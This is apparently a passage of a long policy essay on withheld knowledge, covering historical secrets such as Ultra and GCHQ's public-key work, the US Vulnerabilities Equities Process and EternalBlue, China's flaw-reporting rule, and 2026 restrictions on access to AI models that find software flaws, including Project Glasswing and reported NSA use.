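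These figures compare models' average scores, so they don't measure the lag for a particular discovery. A model that matches another on average may still miss something the other found. The figures also start from a model's release, but a developer can use the model internally before then, as Anthropic did to find November's lattice attack. On the other hand, a competing company with its own closed model may need much less than four months to catch up.

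A rival also has to ask the right question and pay for enough attempts. Suppose a model finds a cipher attack in one run out of 1,000 on average. A company that makes 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of finding it, while someone who downloads an equally good model and makes ten runs has a 1% chance. An answer that needs vast computation could therefore remain exclusive to a few rich companies and states long after everyone has a capable enough model. This becomes less likely if rivals learn that the answer exists, since they then know that the runs are worth paying for.

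A short period of exclusivity also leaves less time to use the knowledge. BUSBY's researchers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so four months of exclusivity would have left them a little over three months to use it. AI may shorten this work too, for both the holder and the rival.

A holder that controls the better model can keep an edge for years, even if each answer stays exclusive for only a few months. If the model finds ten valuable flaws a month and rivals find each one four months later, the holder has about 40 exclusive flaws at any time, because new ones replace those that rivals find. This continues for as long as the holder's model stays ahead, so a lead in models may matter more than how long any one answer stays exclusive.

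### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

A secret can also last for years without giving its holders much advantage. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and governments put much effort into delivering keys safely. Around 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that sharing a secret key beforehand was unnecessary in principle, but he had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different one in 1974.

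GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret. In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, together with a method equivalent to Williamson's. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the system now called RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's. Neither group knew of the British work. GCHQ had held Williamson's method exclusively for about two years and Cocks's for about four, roughly as long as the American nuclear monopoly. It did not reveal that it had been first until 1997, when the methods had been public for about twenty years.

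As far as the public record shows, GCHQ made little use of the discovery while it was exclusive. The calculations were slow and expensive on the computers of the time. The discovery was also hard to exploit alone because, unlike a cipher break, a new way for strangers to communicate safely becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, who had published their version, later founded a company to sell it.

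## Military and intelligence advantage from withheld knowledge

A cipher break, unlike GCHQ's public-key cryptography, is very useful to a single holder, who can read messages that other people wrongly believe are safe. The same is true of a flaw in software that a foreign ministry trusts. But a state that acts on either secret risks alerting its victims and losing the advantage.

### When a secret is worth using

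Let $G$ be the gain from using a secret now, $p$ the chance that using it exposes it, and $V$ the value of keeping it. The state should use the secret only if

$$G > pV.$$

If a secret is worth 100 and a particular use carries a 30% chance of exposure, only a use worth more than 30 is justified. It would make sense to use the secret to stop an invasion worth 60, but not to sink a supply ship worth 10. The risk accumulates with repeated use, so a state that takes a 30% risk five times has only a 17% chance of still having the secret.

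The rule assumes that an unused secret is safe, which is rarely true. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev dealt with this in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014), where they defined persistence, $P$, as the chance that an unused secret still works later, and stealth, $S$, as the chance that a used one does. Leaving aside any discount for delay, the state should use the secret if

$$G > (P-S)V.$$

With $P$ at 100% and $S$ at 70%, the threshold is 30 as before. Now suppose a rival is about to finish a comparable AI model, giving outsiders an 80% chance of soon finding the secret anyway. $P$ falls to 20% and $S$ to 14%, so the threshold falls to 6. Because the secret will probably be worthless soon, the holder loses the main reason for restraint and should use it for almost anything.

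### Cover stories for Ultra

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from enemy messages decrypted in the Second World War, including German military messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. It would be very valuable in the future, so the British worked hard to avoid exposing it. When decrypts gave the route of a convoy carrying supplies to North Africa, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft where the ships' crews would see it. The crews reported the aircraft, and their commanders blamed it for the attack that followed. Early in the war, British officials also disguised decrypts as reports from an invented agent called Boniface. Special units carried the intelligence to commanders, who had orders not to use it in ways that would reveal the source.

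If a cover flight cuts the risk of exposing a source from 30% to 5%, the minimum benefit that justifies using the source falls from 30% to 5% of the source's value, plus the cost of the flight. Cover stories therefore let the British use Ultra more often. The Americans also used one in April 1943, when a decrypted itinerary let them shoot down the aircraft carrying Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's main fleet. They spread the story that coastwatchers had seen him take off.

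Even when the Allies kept their codebreaking secret, routine German improvements could cut off their access. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, although German investigators had repeatedly concluded that Enigma was secure. The Allies could not read most of the submarines' traffic for about ten months.

The most famous story about Ultra, that Churchill let the Germans bomb Coventry in November 1940 to protect the source, is probably false. F. W. Winterbotham, who had helped to organise Ultra's distribution, told the story in 1974. Historians who have studied the records mostly reject it because the decrypts did not clearly identify Coventry as the target in time.

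### Why secret capabilities deter poorly

Ultra helped the Allies win battles, but it could not have deterred Germany from fighting them, because Germany did not know about it. To deter an attack, a state has to let the attacker know what it would face.

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examine this dilemma. A state that reveals a secret military capability can use it to deter or pressure a rival in peacetime, but the rival can then develop a countermeasure. Concealing the capability preserves the advantage for a war but provides little deterrence. Green and Long argue that revealing makes more sense when the state has other capabilities that could replace the revealed one, and when the rival would struggle to respond.

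By these tests, a cipher break is a poor deterrent because the target can switch ciphers, and the holder may have no other way to read its messages. A cheap process for making weapons is easier to exploit in peacetime because a state can display the weapons and still hide the process.

States sometimes try to reveal a capability while hiding how it works. In the 1980s American admirals said openly that they would hunt Soviet missile submarines in a war, but not how they tracked them. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985, had already given the Soviets the keys to a large volume of encrypted naval messages. Many accounts say his spying showed Soviet commanders how easily the Americans could follow their submarines, which the Soviets then made quieter.

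Concealment can also make a war more likely. A rival who underestimates a state may attack when an accurate picture would have stopped it.

### What the nuclear monopoly bought

The atomic bomb avoided part of this problem. After August 1945 everyone knew that the United States had it, and the Soviet Union could not quickly make itself safe from it. The secrets were how to build one and how many there were. Keeping the number secret hid a weakness, because the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947.

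The atomic monopoly did not get the United States the concessions it most wanted from Stalin. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, but they conceded nothing important. The Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, local communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs.

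The main evidence that the American nuclear monopoly brought an advantage is Soviet restraint. Soviet forces did not invade western Europe after most American troops had gone home, and they did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin. The bomb may also have given American leaders the confidence to promise to defend western Europe, which they did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. But the Soviet Union was exhausted and might have held back anyway, so nobody can say how much of its restraint the bomb caused.

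The monopoly also had drawbacks. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Congress stopped nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain built its own bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, passed its design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. As late as July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, but it took place in August 1949.

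The leaders of a state with a known and frightening advantage got less obedience from their rival than they had expected, because Stalin knew they were unwilling to start another war over most disputes.

### The American process for withheld software flaws

The closest existing precedent for a government body that withholds knowledge is the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the interests of different agencies. When a federal agency finds a zero-day, officials use the VEP to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for spying, police work or military operations.

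The government wrote the policy in 2010 and kept it largely secret. Experts demanded more openness after the Shadow Brokers leak, and the White House published a new charter in November 2017, as Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) recounts. The charter gives the decision to an Equities Review Board with members from ten parts of the government: the departments of State, the Treasury, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, Defense and Justice, the budget office, the CIA, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Defense Department's delegation includes the NSA and Cyber Command, and the Justice Department's includes the FBI.

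An agency that finds a new flaw sends it to a secretariat with a recommendation to disclose or restrict it. The secretariat normally alerts the other agencies within one business day, and they then have five business days to agree or object. If any agency objects, the agencies have seven business days to reach agreement before the matter goes to the Board. The Board votes by majority if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the Board decides to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If the Board restricts it, it reconsiders the decision every year.

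The charter lists four groups of considerations:

- **Defence:** how many people use the product, how likely others are to find and exploit the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether users would install a repair.
- **Intelligence, policing and operations:** how useful the flaw is, and whether the agencies have another way to get the same results.
- **Commerce:** how American companies would suffer if people learned that the government had known.
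- **Foreign relations:** how allies and other governments would react.

The Board can also choose an option between silence and full disclosure, such as restricting how agencies use a flaw or publishing advice that protects users without explaining the problem.

Several of the voting agencies may also exploit what the Board withholds. The NSA has the most obvious conflict of interest, because it collects foreign intelligence, defends government systems and runs the secretariat. If someone finds a weakness in a cryptographic function that the NSA has certified, the finding goes to the NSA under the policy, and the NSA submits it to the process. The cipher break, one of the four sample answers, would therefore often go first to the agency with the most use for it.

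This conflict does not always lead to secrecy. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) reports that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers. Michael Daniel oversaw the process in the Obama White House, so he saw these arguments up close and had some reason to defend the process. The White House's explanation of the charter, in Lawfare's *Document*, also stresses that agencies with protective missions take part. But all the participating agencies belong to one government, and no software company, foreign user or independent researcher has a vote.

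Some flaws never reach the Board because an agency's agreement with a private supplier or foreign partner keeps them out of the process. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to open an iPhone belonging to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. An AI company could create the same gap by selling an agency a working tool without disclosing the flaw it uses.

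### What the figures reveal

A law passed in 2019 requires an annual classified report to Congress's intelligence committees. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, it lists how many security flaws agencies submitted, how many they excluded from review and how many they disclosed. The public gets only an appendix, and Senator Ron Wyden published the first one in early 2025.

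The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023. Agencies first submitted 29 of them that year and the other 10 in earlier years, so the government had initially withheld about a quarter of the flaws it disclosed. The annual review evidently leads to the release of some withheld flaws. But because the number still withheld is not public, outsiders cannot tell whether 39 is most of the flaws or a small part. The government also did not know how many of the disclosed flaws the makers had repaired.

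In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them. Jason Healey estimated in 2016 that the government kept dozens of zero-days, far fewer than many critics assumed.

The process also has a weak legal basis. "This is policy not law", Andi Wilson, an analyst at the think tank New America, said in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), adding that any administration could easily change it. Senators had introduced a bill that May to put the process into law, but it did not pass. The charter put the White House cybersecurity coordinator in charge, and the White House abolished that job six months later. The process continued only because later officials chose to keep it.

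### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and got remarkable intelligence from it. They said staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret.

The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, one of the agency's hacking tools. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry worm used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled roughly 19,000 appointments. In June the NotPetya attack used EternalBlue along with other methods, and the White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and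 Russia for NotPetya.

ITPro Today's *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, complained that a flaw stolen from the NSA had harmed customers around the world. The rule $G>pV$ omits this harm, because $V$ is only what the agency loses when a secret gets out. Let $H$ be the loss to others, such as hospitals and shipping companies, and $q$ the chance that someone steals the secret in a given year. Keeping the flaw for another year is justified only if that year's intelligence is worth more than $qH$, but an agency that ignores $H$ will keep the flaw as long as it has any use at all. If $H$ is 900 and the chance of theft is an invented 5%, the year's intelligence must be worth more than 45.

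The case against the NSA has limits, because its warning gave users two months to install the patch before WannaCry and many did not. If the agency had disclosed the flaw five years earlier, some computers would still have been vulnerable in 2017, but probably far fewer.

### The case for keeping some flaws

People who defend keeping flaws secret point out that terrorists, foreign armies and weapons smugglers use the same phones and programs as everyone else. An agency that disclosed every flaw would lose access to these targets or need another way to get it. One alternative is to make companies build in permanent access for the police, which would weaken everyone's security. Using an existing flaw lets an agency target a few people without changing the product.

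Disclosure would also be one-sided, because if the United States reported every flaw it found, Russia and China could fix their own systems and still keep their own zero-days secret. A patch can even help attackers for a time, because they can study it to find the flaw and then attack systems that have not installed it. If others seldom rediscover a flaw, reporting it to the maker gives up a source of intelligence but takes little away from enemies.

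These are good reasons to keep some flaws secret for some time. The argument is strongest for a flaw in a product that few people outside a hostile government use, and much weaker for one in Windows. It also depends on storing the flaws safely, which the Shadow Brokers leak showed even the NSA could not guarantee.

AI weakens the case for keeping software flaws secret. The writer Chang Che argues in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* that flaws governments once hoarded are becoming available to any educated person with an AI model. An agency then has good reason to disclose such a flaw at once, because others may find it and it can still do as much damage. By Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning, the agency also has good reason to use the flaw at once.

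### The clearinghouse of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told the Treasury, in consultation with the NSA and other agencies, to form a clearinghouse that finds and checks software flaws and coordinates repairs. It also invited AI developers to give the government access to their most capable cyber models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The agency's access to Anthropic's Mythos fits this pattern of early access.

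The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) says that participation is voluntary and that companies don't have to report anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. A central store of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target for thieves.

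disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for security researchers, criticises the order for setting no route by which flaws that AI finds would reach defenders. This is a little harsh, as the order does tell the clearinghouse to distribute repairs. The more serious omission concerns the agencies. The order never mentions the VEP, and it does not say whether the NSA may exploit a flaw that it learns about through the clearinghouse before the maker repairs it. Early access to models is subject to "use" requirements, but the order leaves their content to later negotiation.

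The Board would also struggle with the number of flaws, because ten agencies cannot discuss thousands of them one at a time. *Policy Pulse* reports that Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, compared with 39 disclosures in all of fiscal year 2023. Healey and Daniel argue that the coming increase will require the government to change how it decides which flaws to keep for offensive operations.

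### China's reporting rule

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report any flaw they learn of in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rule also restricts publication of a flaw before a repair is ready and forbids people to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The Chinese state can therefore learn of flaws known to private companies, often before they can finish a repair, whereas the American process covers flaws that the government itself finds or acquires.

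In November 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese computing company, reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to the foreign volunteers who maintain it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government as well.

There is good evidence that reports can reach China's intelligence services. *Sleight of Hand* (Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, Atlantic Council, 2023) traces how the ministry shares flaws with a national response centre, whose partners include an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. It is less certain that the services gain much from this. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and that the rule was a likely reason. But the hackers' skills were improving anyway, so the rule may not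 have caused the increase.

The clearest single case predates the 2021 rule. At a Chinese hacking contest in November 2018, a researcher demonstrated a way to break into iPhones. Someone then used the same method to spy on Uyghurs before Apple repaired the flaws in January 2019. American officials concluded that the Chinese government was responsible, according to a 2021 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*. No comparable public case ties a particular report under the rule to a later attack.

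China has since tightened its wider cybersecurity law. *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a security vendor's commentary published by Federal News Network, says the amended law took effect on 1 January 2026, with fines of up to $1.4 million per violation and powers that reach outside the country. If regulators apply such fines to unreported flaws, companies will find the duty to report harder to ignore.

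Central collection has not made China quick to patch its own systems. Che cites data from the tracking company Censys on a severe flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, which researchers found with an OpenAI model in August 2026. A week after the flaw became public, operators in the United States had patched over a quarter of their exposed services, while operators in China had patched only 4%. This is only one case, but a state that learns of flaws early still has to get millions of people to install patches.

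The European Union now has a narrower reporting rule. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers selling in the EU have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, according to *Policy Pulse*. Such reports give a government less exclusive knowledge than China's rule does, because at least one attacker already knows about the flaw.

### Biodefence and the appearance of preparation

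A state that knows of a software flaw can show defensive intent by helping the maker fix it, but a state that holds a pathogen recipe has no such simple proof. To design a vaccine, its scientists may need to grow the organism, study how it spreads and test whether it resists existing medicines. A state preparing an attack would do much of the same work, and it would also want to vaccinate its own soldiers before attacking.

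The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not remove the ambiguity. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, so whether work is legal depends largely on its purpose, and the convention has no inspectors to judge that purpose.

In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same, and had run it with harmless bacteria. It also planned to reproduce a modified form of anthrax that Russian scientists had made, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it. Officials called all three projects defensive. Some arms-control experts thought the bomb, at least, violated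 the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States would probably have objected if another country had built one in secret.

Suspicion of this kind can sustain a weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, deputy head of the agency that ran much of it, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were doing the same. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited American sites and found that the old weapons facilities had long been out of use. His account suggests that access can settle doubts that remain after official denials, though Soviet leaders had other motives and might have continued anyway.

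Keeping dangerous materials for defence also creates risks at home. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's main biodefence laboratory who had worked on anthrax vaccines. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

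A state can reduce suspicion by publishing its list of laboratories, admitting foreign scientists or sharing its vaccines. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange yearly declarations for this purpose, though many do not submit them. Full openness could also help an attacker, because a complete account of a country's vaccines would reveal which diseases they fail to stop.

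## Restricted access to AI-found software flaws in 2026

A list of unrepaired software flaws is useful to an attacker. In the spring of 2026, a private company held such a list, with thousands of entries, and the AI model that had produced it.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through a programme also called Project Glasswing, the company instead gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair important software before other developers had similar models.

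The announcement named Anthropic and eleven other organisations: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

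### What Mythos found and who checked it

By 22 May the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the top two grades on the usual severity scale, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic's own searches had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. They had also found a very old flaw in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times.

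Outsiders cannot check the figure of 10,000 because the partners mostly counted flaws in their own products, and the details stay secret until users have had time to install fixes. Anthropic reports outside checks only for a separate scan, in which it used Mythos to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 (91%) to be real and 1,094 (62%) to be as serious as the model had estimated.

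If the unexamined flaws are like the ones in this sample, the count would fall from 6,202 to nearly 3,900. That projection is too high if the firms examined the most convincing reports first.

Some users of Mythos published their own results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These figures are more convincing than a count of flaws alone because Mozilla's programmers had to write the fixes. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks.

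A researcher with early access was less impressed and told Reuters that AI for finding flaws had been available for "months if not years". This is consistent with the other results, since older models could also find many flaws. The remark suggests that the restriction kept a better tool from the public, and that attackers already had weaker ones.

### From discovery to repair

When Mythos identifies a possible flaw in open-source software, Anthropic or one of the security firms reproduces it, reassesses its severity, and checks whether a fix already exists before sending a report to the maintainers. Anthropic normally waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner.

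By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Anthropic therefore had a store of withheld knowledge that included about 1,280 serious flaws for which it had seen no fix, and more than 4,000 that Mythos had flagged but nobody had examined.

Anthropic had a good reason for the delay, because a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Others asked for unchecked reports, and Anthropic sent 1,129. It also published a cryptographic hash of the details of many unrepaired flaws, a kind of fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew.

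### Who had the model

At least one of the unnamed participants was reportedly an intelligence agency. Two unnamed sources said in April that the NSA was using Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. The Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had earlier declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. It was unclear how the NSA was using Mythos, though other participants mostly used it to search their own systems. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute.

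An agency that breaks into foreign networks had Anthropic's Mythos model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for defending American networks, did not. CISA helps to protect power plants, banks and civilian government networks. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* cites two sources for the agency's lack of access and adds that Anthropic had briefed it on what Mythos could do. Nobody has shown that anyone kept CISA out on purpose. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff and may have been slow to ask.

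Two members of Congress objected that the Defense Department could not test its systems with a tool that Amazon and Microsoft already had (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Houlahan Demand Pentagon Explain Cybersecurity Capability Gap*). They may have been partly wrong, because one of Axios' sources said that parts of the department other than the NSA were also using it.

At a closed meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to the AI model, and they refused, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a *New York Times* report. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

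### The White House opposes wider access

In late April Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos. On 29 April an administration official said the White House opposed the plan, Lowenkron and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, attributed the opposition to a shortage of computing power. Officials feared that with more users, the government could no longer use Mythos effectively. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, was among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

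Anthropic denied this. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that talks about admitting more organisations were continuing.

Officials also had grounds to worry about security, because each additional organisation with access is another place where unauthorised users could get in. Bloomberg had reported that a few members of a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

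If the *Journal*'s account is right, officials put the government's use of the model ahead of its use by about 70 other organisations. They may have done so without wanting to keep those organisations ignorant. Telling one more person a secret takes nothing from those who already know it, but a model runs on a limited number of computers, so its current users have a reason to keep others out even if they don't care about secrecy.

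At the same time, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use Mythos despite the supply-chain designation, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). Much of this policy came out of private negotiations. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, told Axios that regulating by contract gives much power to whichever agency negotiates it.

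### The confidentiality terms

Participants in Glasswing had signed non-disclosure agreements. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that these agreements stopped participants from telling other organisations about the flaws they found (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *RELEASE: Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action*, 2026). He gave the example of a large hospital that uses Mythos and finds a flaw in software that smaller hospitals also run. Under the agreement, as he understood it, the large hospital could protect itself but could not warn the others.

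On 18 May, the day Gottheimer's office released the letter, news came that Anthropic had loosened the terms. Partners could now share findings with regulators, other companies in their industry, open-source maintainers and the public, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, which cites Reuters. Anthropic had told partners about the change in the preceding days, so the letter's release did not cause it, though earlier pressure may have.

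The old terms may not have been selfish. A company that finds a flaw in its own systems wants to repair it before others hear of it, and a warning sent to hundreds of hospitals may also reach a criminal. That is a good reason to keep a finding secret for a few weeks, or to let its owner decide who hears of it, but not to forbid willing partners from warning others.

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, though smaller banks use much of the same software. From 7 April until the terms changed in May, JPMorganChase could have gained an edge over smaller banks just by following the agreement. Nobody has published a case of a smaller bank being harmed for lack of a warning. Under the new terms, partners may share useful findings but can still keep them to themselves.

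### The June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic said it would admit about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing. In April the White House had opposed an expansion less than half as large. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company had worked closely with the US government in the weeks before the announcement. The new total would be about 200, though several news reports wrongly gave it as 150.

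The new members came from more than 15 countries, and many ran power, water, health or communications systems. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools eventually. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

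*Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and Samsung among the new members. Another new member was the Australian Signals Directorate, which, like the NSA, collects foreign intelligence and defends its government's networks.

### Reported offensive use at the NSA

In the same week, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help the agency use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper that the model would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China or Iran.

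The report rests on unnamed sources, and later accounts differ on how much it establishes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* describes the NSA as already using the model for such operations and leaves open only whether the engineers take part. Paganini more cautiously writes that the engineers were there to help the agency use it. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report. No public evidence shows that Mythos has helped anyone break into a particular foreign network, though the NSA would have good reason to hide it if it had.

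A person close to Anthropic defended the arrangement to the *Financial Times*, arguing that building a good attack is the best way to build a good defence and that adversaries will build attacking systems anyway. This is partly right, because defenders do learn from attacks on their own systems, but breaking into someone else's needs a separate justification based on the value of intelligence. Paganini objects that nobody has confirmed any legal framework or congressional oversight for the work. In August an NSA official told Defense One (2026) that people at the agency would always check that its use of AI complied with the law. Outsiders would have to rely on the agency's own account of these internal checks.

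The agency also used Mythos for defence. In June a US official said the model had found flaws in classified American systems during a government test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

Glasswing conflicts with the NSA's offensive work. Once Microsoft fixes a Windows flaw that Mythos found, the NSA can no longer use that flaw against targets that install the fix. Mythos would be most valuable to the agency for attacking products that no Glasswing partner makes or checks, such as software written in China for Chinese customers. Any flaw the NSA finds in such products should go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but the public would probably not learn the outcome.

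### Restrictions on later models

Governments and other companies soon adopted similar limits. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a few government-approved partners, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, had chosen the Mythos participants itself, though the White House had objected to some of its choices. Axios called the request to OpenAI the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

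OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it named Astra its first model to reach "Critical", a cyber-risk threshold in its own safety framework, and said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The version for ordinary customers refuses only advanced cyber requests, so the public can still use most of the model's abilities.

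Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement. On 6 October it announced a programme with three levels of access for security professionals and placed the existing Glasswing members in one of them. On 9 November it released one model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, each with different safeguards. Only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use the Mythos version, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

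Verified access also has commercial value. Glasswing had no Indian members at first, and an Indian trade association reportedly complained that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. When Data Ingenious, an email provider in Jaipur, gained access to Mythos 5.2 in November, it issued a press release. Its chief executive wrote that the model's security was "now delivered to our customers", but the company had not said what it had used the model for.

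### An undisclosed weakness in encryption

The closest case to a withheld answer is what unnamed AI companies told American agencies before the 2 December warning about cryptography. A US official said that the warning concerned a different discovery from the lattice attack that Anthropic had published two days before it, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report. Earlier, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, had thought it unclear whether the warning referred to that attack, because the NSA had mentioned several companies and had not changed its advice on lattice-based standards.

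Some private companies know at least part of what was discovered. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He said he could not yet give all the details. Cloudflare, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle joined the leading AI companies in a statement supporting the government's advice, though a company could sign without having seen the discovery.

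The NSA told the operators of sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. None of those methods has the government's approval for such systems anyway, and the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken them, so the list may reveal nothing about the weakness.

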